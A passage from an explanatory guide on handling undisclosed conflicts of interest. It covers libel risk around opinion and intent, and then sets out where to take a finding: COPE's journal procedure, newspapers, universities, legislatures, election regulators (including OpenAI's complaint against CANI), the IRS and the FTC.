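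In both countries, calling a statement an opinion offers little protection if it implies a false fact. "I think she is in the industry's pocket", for example, can imply a payment. Repeating someone else's accusation can be as risky as making it. Claims about intent need particular care. In Ragnar Rylander's libel suit, the campaigners had proved his secret employment by the first trial but needed another year and a half to defend the word "fraud". A lawyer should read any report that accuses a named person of concealment or fraud before publication.

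### Where to take a finding

A complaint about an academic article should go first to the journal, which can attach the missing information to the article itself. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has a procedure for this, COPE's *Undisclosed conflict of interest in a published article* (2021):

1. The editor thanks the reader who reported the tie and contacts the authors.
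2. If the authors supply the details, the editor points out how serious the omission was. If they deny a conflict, the editor explains the journal's policy and gets a signed statement from each of them.
3. The editor decides whether a conflict existed. COPE advises involving the author's institution if the author denies it or the editor suspects misconduct.
4. If there was a conflict, the editor considers whether it affected the article or its peer review. If not, the journal corrects only the statement of interests. If it did, the journal corrects the text as well or retracts the article.
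5. The editor tells the reader the outcome, including when the article stands unchanged.

A complaint to a journal should quote the journal's policy, give the dates of the tie and leave out the author's motives. Such complaints can lead to corrections. In 2018 ProPublica and the New York Times reported that José Baselga, a leading cancer researcher, had not disclosed company payments in dozens of articles. Baselga said the omissions were unintentional, but he resigned from his post at a New York cancer hospital, and journals published corrected disclosures.

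A newspaper's opinion editor can add a line about the tie to the online version of the article, even if the paper never asked the author about it. The corrections desk may refuse, because an omission isn't always an error under the paper's policy. The paper can also stop publishing the author, as the Financial Times did with Roger Scruton.

A university can check whether an employee reported the income and had permission for the work, though it may keep the result private. It can also change its rules in response to a finding. The Smithsonian tightened its disclosure policy after the Willie Soon documents became public.

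Legislative committees can ask a witness for written answers and add them to the record, but they can also ask for too much. In February 2015, days after the Soon story, Representative Raúl Grijalva wrote to seven universities about the funding of academics who had testified on climate change. The letters also asked for correspondence about the testimony. Scientific societies objected, and Grijalva conceded that this request was an overreach.

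Election regulators can investigate and fine groups that hide the source of campaign money. In 2013, two non-profits agreed to pay $1 million to settle a case brought by California's Fair Political Practices Commission and attorney general over the undisclosed source of about $15 million in campaign money. OpenAI filed a complaint against CANI with the same commission, alleging that the group had broken lobbying law and had hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. ChainCatcher adds that OpenAI suspected CANI of inventing its leaders' identities. CANI has denied any ties to Musk. A complaint doesn't prove its allegations, so a report should identify who filed it and check whether the commission has ruled.

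The IRS takes complaints about non-profits and can fine a group or revoke its tax exemption, but confidentiality rules generally prevent it from telling the complainant what it did. A group that omits donors' names from the public copy of its tax return has usually done nothing wrong, so a complaint needs another basis, such as a false figure or a charity campaigning for a candidate.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against undisclosed advertising. In 2015 the online video network Machinima settled the commission's charges that it had paid people to praise Microsoft's Xbox One on YouTube without making them disclose the payments. That case involved a consumer product, and the commission's power over a paid video on AI policy is much less certain. A complaint about such a video should include the whole post, since the wording could decide whether it counts as advertising.
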